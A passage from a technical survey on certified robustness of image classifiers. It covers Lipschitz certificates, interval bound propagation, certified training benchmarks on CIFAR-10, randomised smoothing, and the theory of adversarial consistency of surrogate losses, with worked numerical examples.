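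This has already caused failures. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a formally verified certifier and found exploitable faults in GloRo's published code. In one case, GloRo's code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt. Because it trains with low-precision arithmetic, numerical errors throughout the network, not only in the final certification step, could affect whether its claim that K = 1 holds.

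### Do Lipschitz limits cost expressiveness?

Critics of layer-by-layer limits point to |x|, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of the network's two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 leaves |x|/2. This suggested that ReLU networks whose layers are each limited this way could represent only some of the functions that satisfy the overall limit.

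Several results have weakened the objection. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, though with distances measured by the ℓ∞ norm. Murari and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for residual ReLU networks with a single output. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown. The next month, Goujon proved that case for ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks whose layers all have a spectral norm of at most 1. On any closed and bounded region, such networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 arbitrarily closely. Goujon verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The limit shown by the |x| example therefore applies to small networks rather than the whole class.

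A limit that holds everywhere might be stricter than necessary, since a classifier only has to be smooth near real images. Leino and colleagues prove that such a limit needn't reduce certified accuracy on a finite dataset. If a classifier has certificates at ε based on its local slopes, images from different classes must be more than 2ε apart. Another classifier can then use the distance to a boundary midway between the classes as its score. Its slope is the same everywhere, and it certifies all the same images.

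These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but training may not find them. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's best clean accuracy is 57.0%, while the undefended transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested reached 84.19%. Part of the gap may come from the architecture. Standard attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

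In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to losing clean accuracy and having to give up existing classifiers, so they use the same inequality to detect attacks instead. If a change within ε turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, the wrong class can lead by at most √2 · K · ε, because it was behind before the change. Rejecting every input whose margin is at most √2 · K · ε therefore catches every successful attack within ε. GloRo's ⊥ class applies almost the same threshold.

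No useful K is available for an ordinary network, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value for each input. They rejected every adversarial example they tested on a CIFAR-10 network, but could certify only 62–82% of the rejections. False alarms can be frequent. One detector rejected 93.6% of clean images at a budget of 0.5. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

### Certificates for every pixel

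These certificates take little computation, which matters most when a network makes many predictions at once, as in semantic segmentation, where it assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes a certified radius for each pixel's label. An attacker has to divide one limited movement of the outputs among all the pixels, so if the input change has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the squared radii of the labels that change can't add up to more than ε². The number of squared radii that can be added, smallest first, before the total exceeds ε² is therefore an upper limit on how many labels can change.

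If every pixel's label has a radius of 0.01 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can change at most 0.5²/0.01² = 2,500 labels, or about 0.24% of a 1024 × 1024 image. Massena and colleagues certify street scenes of this size in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than methods based on random noise.

### Why ℓ2 certificates say little about ℓ∞ budgets

The usual ℓ2 test radius of 36/255 looks larger than the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the numbers measure different things. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets an attacker change every input value by ε, and if there are d values, the change can have an ℓ2 length of

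ε√d

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. That is 12 times the usual test radius of 36/255, which covers changes to every value of only up to 0.65/255, less than the smallest step in an eight-bit image. A radius of 108/255 covers changes of up to 1.9/255. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.66/255, and covering the usual 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1.

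An image without a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 may still be robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the certificate can be loose and most changes of that ℓ2 length exceed the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 36 levels, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow. LipNeXt's certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with the AutoAttack results at 8/255 for other surrogates.

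The Lipschitz argument also works directly in the ℓ∞ norm, where the certified radius is margin/(2K) and K measures both input and logit changes in that norm. However, Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layer constants gives a loose bound on K in this norm. For example, an orthogonal layer that rotates two-dimensional inputs by 45° preserves ℓ2 length but can increase the largest coordinate by a factor of 1.41, turning (1, 1) into (0, 1.41). Ten such rotations equal one 90° rotation, which never increases the largest coordinate, but the product of their ten factors is 32.

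## Can a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss be trained directly?

PGD can miss a harmful change even on a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a picture of an eight that a classifier still recognised after an attack of 200 PGD steps from ten starting points. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the classifier label it a two. Certified training instead minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound applies to one image and one perturbation budget, whereas a global Lipschitz limit holds for all inputs.

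### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the range of values that each unit of the network can take. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel lies in an interval with its original value as the centre μ and ε as the radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The radius uses absolute values because each input may move in whichever direction pushes the output further. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval, μ − r and μ + r, and computes a new centre and radius from the results.

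At the output, IBP takes the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class:

ẑ_y = μ_y − r_y, ẑ_j = μ_j + r_j

Cross-entropy rises when the correct logit falls or another logit rises. Its value at ẑ is therefore never lower than the true worst-case loss.

An example network has two inputs, two ReLU units and two logits. The units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the logits are z₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₁ + h₂. The input is (0.5, 0.4), the first class is correct and ε is 0.1.

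| Stage | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Before ReLU | 0.7 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| After ReLU | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Logits | 1.1 to 2.2 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The worst logits are 1.1 for the correct class and 1.4 for the other. They give a margin of −0.3 and a loss of 0.854, so this calculation can't certify the prediction.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound by skipping the last layer's intervals and bounding the margin directly. Here the margin is z₁ − z₂ = h₁ − 2h₂, which is at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. The loss bound is now 0.644, which is below ln 2, so no allowed change can alter the prediction.

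The true lowest margin is 0.3, at the input (0.6, 0.3), where the loss is 0.554. IBP gives a lower margin because it bounds the two units separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. It combines h₁ = 0.7, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.6.

These errors build up with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of between 10 and 100. A network trained on the bound has to keep its intervals narrow, which leaves it less freedom to fit the data.

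### Training on the bound

Computing the intervals takes about as much work as two forward passes. Starting with the full budget makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and slowly raise it. Their objective also includes the ordinary loss:

κL(z) + (1 − κ)L(ẑ)

The weight κ starts at 1 and typically falls to ½. Only the second term is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the total can be lower than that loss.

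IBP gives very loose bounds for an ordinary network, but a network trained on them adapts until they become fairly tight. Using IBP, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier results came from methods with more elaborate bounds.

### Tighter relaxations

In 2018, Wong and Kolter published one of those more elaborate bounds, a convex relaxation. It replaces ReLU with a simpler region that contains every value ReLU could produce. Suppose the value v entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The relaxation confines the output to the strip between two parallel lines:

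λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l), where λ = u/(u − l)

In the example, the second unit has l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, so λ is 0.75 and h₂ is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. The first unit is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Substituting both into the margin gives

margin ≥ −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.15

The right-hand side is linear in the input, so its worst case has the same formula as for a linear classifier. The right-hand side equals 0.6 at the original input, and an attacker can lower it by up to ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The resulting bound of 0.3 equals the true lowest margin. In larger networks this method is usually not exact, but it accounts for shared inputs, which IBP ignores.

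This takes more computation, because every hidden layer needs its own linear bounds, traced back to the pixels. CROWN-IBP reduces the computation by using IBP for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output. It also gives 0.3 in the example. During training, the published CROWN-IBP method gradually switches from this combined bound to plain IBP.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

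Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds usually make worse training objectives. They trained the same networks with each of five bounds and certified each result with the bound used to train it. Their tightness score measures how well each bound certifies a fixed, ordinarily trained MNIST network over a range of perturbation budgets. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, at budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

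| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Wong–Kolter | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

CROWN uses linear bounds in every layer, while hBox uses intervals only for ReLUs that might switch on or off. IBP has the loosest bound but the best results on both datasets. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse with a perfect optimiser, so the tighter bounds' worse results must come from the optimisation.

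Part of their explanation is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a network outputs 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x is between −1 and 1 and the weight w is close to zero. The lowest possible output is 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN bounds ReLU from below with a line, either 0 or ReLU's input, depending on whether that input's interval lies mostly below or above zero. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses 0 and the bound is 1. When w is slightly positive, CROWN uses x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, so the bound drops to about 0, and the gradient doesn't reflect this drop.

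The other part is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope λ = u/(u − l) is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and later layers combine many such fractions. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights along a straight line and worked out how complicated the bound could become. The IBP bound stays piecewise linear, but in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the Wong–Kolter bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function has many dips and flat regions where gradient descent can get stuck.

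The table supports this explanation only loosely, because IBP differs from the other bounds in more than these two properties. A more controlled experiment trained with loosened versions of IBP on MNIST. Widening every interval before a ReLU by 1 on each side gave 80.0% certified accuracy. A tighter version, whose widening varied between 0 and 1 with occasional jumps, gave 81.8%. Making the jumps a thousand times as frequent, at similar tightness, reduced this to 57.0%. Discontinuity alone can therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy, though a few jumps may lower it by less than the extra tightness raises it.

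Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing one defect often introduced another, and no repaired version beat IBP.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Networks trained with IBP have low accuracy on unaltered images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retuned the main certified training methods on a common seven-layer network. Ordinary training gave 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and IBP at 8/255 gave 48.51%. Several newer methods therefore aim for a loss between the one an attack finds and the one IBP computes.

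SABR, a method by Müller and colleagues, does this with a smaller box. It runs PGD and places a box of radius τ = λε around the point it finds, where λ is now a chosen fraction. If the box extends beyond the budget, SABR moves it back inside, then applies IBP only to this box. SABR is equivalent to min-max training when τ = 0 and to IBP when τ = ε. Müller and colleagues prove that, under an assumption that fits trained networks, the average width of a ReLU layer's output intervals grows more than proportionally with the width of its input intervals, so halving the box more than halves the average output width at such a layer.

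In the two-unit example, PGD would find (0.6, 0.3). With λ = 0.5, the box has radius 0.05 and its centre moves to (0.55, 0.35). The first unit then lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This is between the true worst margin of 0.3 and IBP's bound of 0.1. It is a valid bound for the whole budget here only because the box contains the worst input.

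In 2024, De Palma and colleagues generalised the idea to expressive losses. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, defines them as losses with a setting α that equal the attack loss at α = 0 and the certified bound at α = 1, and rise continuously in between. SABR is one example. MTL-IBP is another, and simply averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

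With α = 0.5, the example gives ½(0.554 + 0.644) = 0.599. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598.

For α below 1, these losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. A verifier, a program that checks each test image, provides the proof after training. When its bound is too loose, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes a tighter bound for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image.

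Including the bound in the training loss makes verification practical. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues' min-max network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten test images within the time limit. De Palma checked 500 images on a similar network and certified 1.2% of them. Many of the other predictions may well be robust, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

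### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The newest methods replace the ordinary attack loss with guidance from a teacher, a network trained with min-max training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network's last hidden layer to resemble the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which instead matches the network's class probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's probabilities on the originals, and adds the IBP loss. The table gives accuracy in percent. All methods except SortNet use the same seven-layer ReLU architecture.

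| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

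At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds has clearly helped. AD-CERT is 9 points ahead of IBP in certified accuracy and almost 12 in clean accuracy. At 8/255, it leads IBP by only 0.56 points in certified accuracy, and the best result comes from SortNet, a non-ReLU architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this budget.

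For these networks, accuracy under attack is only slightly higher than certified accuracy. AD-CERT has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so a better verifier could add almost nothing to the certified figure. AD-CERT's min-max teacher had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.55% on clean images.

Tuning accounts for some of the apparent progress. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, automatically searched the settings of four methods, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. Their CROWN-IBP networks reached 60.94% certified and 76.33% clean accuracy at 2/255, far above the figures in the table. Much of the gain came from restoring the gradual change in κ, which later researchers had dropped. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% certified and 50.98% clean accuracy.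 Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this budget has stalled. Results varied by up to half a point across random seeds, about as much as AD-CERT's lead over IBP.

Researchers in this field also commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy got worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

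### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds remain weak on larger problems. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist averaged 14.12% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 1/255. Randomised smoothing provides a certificate without analysing the network's internal calculations. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

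Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and suppose it exceeds one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no ℓ2 change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share p of the values fall. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers an ℓ∞ change of about 2.9/255.

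If the network's decision boundary is flat and the image lies at distance d from it, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this probability equal to p gives the formula d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). According to the theorem, a flat boundary is the worst case among all networks with the same p.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If raising σ to 1 makes the images so hard to recognise that p falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

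Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on a sample of votes. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same class, p is at least about 0.866 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the radius from 0.64 to about 0.55. The guarantee therefore has up to a one in 1,000 chance of claiming too large a radius. A small sample also limits the radius. At σ = 0.5 and the same confidence, 100 unanimous votes certify at most 0.75, 1,000 certify 1.23, and 100,000 certify 1.91. Zhang and colleagues note that smoothing needs hundreds to thousands of forward passes per prediction, which they consider too slow for real-time use.

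### Maximising the radius without attacks

A network usually needs training on noisy images before its votes are consistent enough to certify a useful radius. MACER, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2020, also trains the network to enlarge the radius itself. The vote share has no useful gradient, because each vote goes entirely to one class. MACER therefore averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies, for which the same kind of radius formula holds. Write p̄_y for the average probability of the correct class and p̄_j for the highest average among the others. The loss is

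−log p̄_y + λ · (σ/2) · max( 0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(p̄_j)] )

where λ sets the weight of the second term, which applies only to images that the averaged probabilities classify correctly. The expression in square brackets, multiplied by σ/2, is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is again 0.64. If the runner-up's average falls to 0.05 and the rest goes to other classes, it rises to 0.73. The limit γ stops the reward once the radius is large enough. Without it, images with p̄_y close to 1 would produce enormous gradients, because Φ⁻¹ rises without limit there.

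The objective does not require a search for harmful changes. Zhai and colleagues report larger average certified radii than those of adversarially trained smoothed classifiers, with less training time. The values computed in training are only estimates from a few noisy copies, and each certified prediction still requires the full vote.

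## Does minimising the surrogate also minimise the robust error?

Min-max training lowers the worst-case loss, but the robust classification error matters in use. This error is the share of inputs that an allowed change can push into the wrong class. If the worst-case loss were near zero, the error would be too, but nobody has achieved this on CIFAR-10. The strongest network that Robey and colleagues attacked still failed on 29% of test images at 8/255. When the loss can't reach zero, min-max training needs another justification, namely that bringing the loss to its lowest achievable value also minimises the error. This can fail for the usual losses, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when.

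### Robust error, surrogate risk and consistency

Most of the theory covers two classes, +1 and −1, and a single score f(x). A positive score means class +1 and any other score means class −1. The product y·f(x) acts as the margin, and the loss is some decreasing function φ of it. The logistic loss, φ(t) = log(1 + e^{−t}), is cross-entropy for two classes. The hinge loss is φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). Two quantities then describe a score function under attack:

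robust error = probability that some x′ within ε of x gets the wrong class

surrogate risk = E[ max_{x′} φ(y·f(x′)) ]

A loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, whenever the surrogate risk of a sequence of score functions approaches its lowest possible value, the robust error also approaches its own lowest possible value. If this holds for every distribution, the loss is simply called adversarially consistent. The definition allows any score function, however complicated, so consistency doesn't depend on the network or the optimiser.

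One case is easy. An attack that succeeds brings the margin to zero or below, where the loss is at least φ(0), and therefore

robust error ≤ surrogate risk / φ(0)

For the logistic loss, φ(0) is ln 2, so a surrogate risk of 0.1 means a robust error of at most 14.4%. Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that this kind of bound is enough to show that minimising the surrogate also minimises the robust error whenever the best possible robust error is zero, as it is if the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. The question is harder when the classes overlap, or when the attacker can make them overlap.

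### Why convex losses work without an attacker

Without an attacker, the loss at an input depends only on the score at that input, so the best score function is simply the best score at each point. Suppose that a share η of the examples at some point belong to class +1. With a score of α, the average loss there is

ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α)

If η is 0.8, the average logistic loss is lowest at a score of ln 4, or about 1.39, where it is 0.500. A score of zero or below gives an average loss of at least 0.693, so a function that gets many such points wrong can't come close to the lowest possible loss. The same argument works for every η except ½, where both answers are equally good and neither is a mistake. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent in this ordinary sense exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The hinge and logistic losses both qualify,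 with slopes of −1 and −½.

This argument fails when there is an attacker. The loss at one input now depends on the scores throughout the surrounding ball, and neighbouring balls overlap, so the best score function can no longer be found one point at a time. Points with η = ½ are also no longer harmless. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that scores that shrink towards zero in such a region can still be positive in some places and negative in others, and the attacker can move an input from one to the other.

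### The ball counterexample

Meunier and colleagues used this to prove that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. In a one-ball version of their example, both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε, each with half of the data. Every point gets a score of 1/n, except the centre, which gets −1/n.

Every point of the ball is within ε of the centre, so an attacker can move any example of class +1 to the centre, where the classifier answers −1. The classifier already misclassifies examples of class −1 everywhere except at the centre, and an attacker can make it misclassify those at the centre by moving them slightly. The robust error is therefore 100% for every n. A classifier that always answers +1 gets half of the examples right under any attack.

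For both classes the worst margin is −1/n, so the surrogate risk is φ(−1/n). With the logistic loss, this is 0.744 for n = 10, 0.698 for n = 100 and 0.6936 for n = 1,000, and it falls towards ln 2 ≈ 0.6931. No function can achieve a lower surrogate risk than ln 2, because the classes are identical and even the ordinary loss must average at least that much. The sequence therefore minimises the surrogate risk, but its robust error stays at twice the lowest achievable level.

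The example still works without the artificial-looking single point. The score can rise steadily from −1/n at the centre to 1/n a short distance away. With a slope of K, the dip is only 2/(nK) wide, and both the robust error and the surrogate risk stay the same. Limiting the Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough to rule out the failure.

### Which losses pass

In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the ball is the only kind of obstacle. A loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

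min_α [ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ] < φ(0)

The left side is the best average loss at a point where both classes are equally likely, and the right side is the loss for a score of zero. If the inequality holds, the best scores stay at least some fixed distance from zero, whatever η is. The surrogate risk of a function that stays near zero and keeps changing sign therefore can't approach the minimum.

A convex loss φ always fails the condition, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). The smallest average is φ(0) itself, reached at α = 0, so the two sides of the condition are equal. For example, the hinge loss at α = 1 has φ(1) = 0 and φ(−1) = 2, which average to 1, the same as φ(0).

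The ρ-margin loss is a hinge with a ceiling:

φ(t) = min( 1, max(0, 1 − t/ρ) )

The loss equals 1 at zero. At α = ρ the two values are 0 and 1, and their average of ½ is less than 1, so the loss passes the test. On the ball, the sign-changing scores have a surrogate risk of 1 for every n, whereas a constant score of ρ, which gives the better classifier, now has a lower risk of ½.

Non-convexity alone does not make a loss consistent. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t) is non-convex, but its values at α and −α sum to 1, so their average is always ½, the same as its value at zero. Shifting the curve to the right makes the loss consistent. With 1/(1 + e^{t−1}), the value at zero is 0.731, while the average still approaches ½ for large scores. Meunier and colleagues proposed a family of such shifted losses and conjectured that they were consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed.

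These losses have a practical drawback. The ρ-margin loss is flat for every misclassified input, so its gradient can't help correct the mistake. A shifted sigmoid is nearly flat for badly misclassified inputs. Cross-entropy doesn't flatten out in either case, which is probably one reason min-max training still uses it.

### Data with one best classifier

A single bad example is little evidence about ordinary data. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) shows that for data with a probability density, the usual convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when there is essentially one classifier with the lowest possible robust error.

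Two classifiers that both reach the lowest robust error are essentially the same if every classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other also reaches it. On the ball, "always +1" and "always −1" are both best, with an error of 50%. They agree nowhere, so every classifier meets the agreement condition, including one with an error of 100%. The two are therefore different solutions, and the convex loss fails. The uniform distribution on a ball has a density, so having a density is not enough to prevent this failure.

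For two normal distributions on a line with the same spread but different means, the best robust classifier is essentially unique exactly when the budget ε is less than half the distance between the means. With a budget of half the distance, an attacker can shift both distributions to the midpoint between their means and make them identical, so no classifier can beat a constant answer. If the distributions have the same mean but different spreads, the best classifier is unique at every budget.

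In a later paper, Frank calls the failures "rather atypical", which is plausible but unproven. Frank also describes data that has a unique best ordinary classifier but no unique best robust classifier at any positive ε. The worked examples are one-dimensional, and Frank lists a general method for higher dimensions as an open problem, so it is not known whether CIFAR-10 or ImageNet has an essentially unique best robust classifier. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart and their labels are reliable, the best robust error is zero and the difficulty disappears, at least for a network flexible enough to come close to the best classifier.

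### How fast the robust error falls

Consistency describes what happens in a limit that training never reaches. A surrogate risk bound is more useful because it gives an upper limit on the excess error for a given excess risk. The excess error is how far the robust error is above its minimum, and the excess risk is how far the surrogate risk is above its own.

Even without an attacker, how quickly the excess error falls as the excess surrogate risk falls depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess risk. For the logistic loss, it can be as large as about √(2 × excess risk), so an excess risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of about 14 percentage points, and cutting that tenfold requires cutting the excess risk a hundredfold. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, shows that this square-root relationship holds for all smooth margin-based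 losses in two-class problems.

Frank's 2025 paper gives the first such bounds for the risks used in min-max training. C(η) denotes the lowest average loss at a point where a fraction η of the examples belong to class +1.

| Situation | Largest possible excess error |
|---|---|
| The best robust error is zero | excess risk / φ(0) |
| The loss is adversarially consistent | 2.62 × excess risk / (φ(0) − C(½)) |
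| After the best attack, η is at least a away from ½ everywhere | 2.62 × excess risk / (φ(0) − C(½ − a)) |
| The best robust classifier is essentially unique | a curve that depends on the data |

The first three bounds are linear, so halving the excess risk halves the bound on the excess error. The constant 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2, which comes from the proof and may be larger than necessary. For the ρ-margin loss, φ(0) − C(½) is ½ and the table gives a factor of 5.24, but a separate proof lowers it to 1. The ball example shows that the factor can't be lower than 1, because the excess risk and excess error of the sign-changing scores are both exactly ½.

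The third row applies to convex losses too. Its condition concerns the data after an attacker has moved each class by up to ε to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two separate intervals. Three quarters of the labels are +1 in one interval and three quarters are −1 in the other. As long as ε is at most half the gap between the intervals, the best attack doesn't change these proportions, so a is ¼. For the logistic loss, C(¼) is 0.562 and the factor is 2.62/0.131, or about 20. An excess risk of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error of at most 20%. For the hinge loss, the factor is only 5.24. For any convex loss, the factor grows without limit as a approaches zero, and at a = 0 consistency can fail.

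Two overlapping normal distributions always leave some inputs close to 50/50, so only the bound in the last row covers this case. That bound weakens as more of the attacked data lies near 50/50. If the distributions have equal spreads, it weakens as ε approaches half the distance between the means, and fails at that point.

### Calibration and restricted model classes

The results so far allow f to be any function. In practice, training is limited to a family H of functions, such as linear classifiers or networks of a given architecture. H-consistency is the corresponding definition for H. A loss is H-consistent if approaching the lowest surrogate risk within H also means approaching the lowest robust error within H.

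Proofs of consistency usually start from calibration, which is the same requirement applied to data concentrated at a single point with mixed labels. In ordinary classification with unrestricted functions, calibration and consistency are equivalent, so it is enough to check one point at a time. Under attack, calibration is still necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) began this line of work with linear classifiers in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They showed that convex losses aren't calibrated under attack, proposed non-convex losses that are, and concluded from this that the non-convex losses were also consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, showed that this last step was wrong, although the calibration results held up apart from small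 differences in definition. They also showed that the worst case of a convex loss over the budget, which min-max training minimises, isn't calibrated for generalised linear models or for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In their experiments on simulated data, many calibrated losses were not H-consistent.

Awasthi and colleagues also proved that the ρ-margin loss is H-consistent for linear classifiers and some other simple families, provided that some member of the family reaches the lowest surrogate risk. This condition is hard to check for a deep network.

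Awasthi and colleagues also conclude that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent under attack. This seems to contradict Frank and Niles-Weed, because the ρ-margin loss is continuous and meets their later criterion. But the two papers use different definitions. For example, Awasthi and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both classes, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed treat it as a prediction of −1. Meunier and colleagues warn that such small differences can make results inaccurate, and they note that published papers in this area contradict one another. Natalie Frank is an author of both the earlier and the later paper, and the 2025 bounds rely on the later criterion, so the later criterion is the one to use for worst-case losses and unrestricted functions.

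Zhong's thesis combines the restricted families with surrogate risk bounds. No useful bound exists for the worst case of a convex loss or of the unshifted sigmoid under mild assumptions that most families in practice satisfy, but there are explicit bounds for the ρ-margin loss. Zhong also derives smooth adversarial versions of a family of multi-class losses that includes cross-entropy, and proves H-consistency guarantees for them. In the thesis's experiments, networks trained on these losses had higher clean and robust accuracy than those trained with a strong version of TRADES in every setting. This is some evidence that the theory can guide the choice of a loss, although it doesn't show that consistency caused the higher accuracy.

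### An attacker who maximises the wrong quantity

Robey and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies only when there are at least three classes. The defender minimises cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on the error. In min-max training, the attacker maximises the same bound, which can be high even where there is no error.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each, so the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong with a cross-entropy of 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

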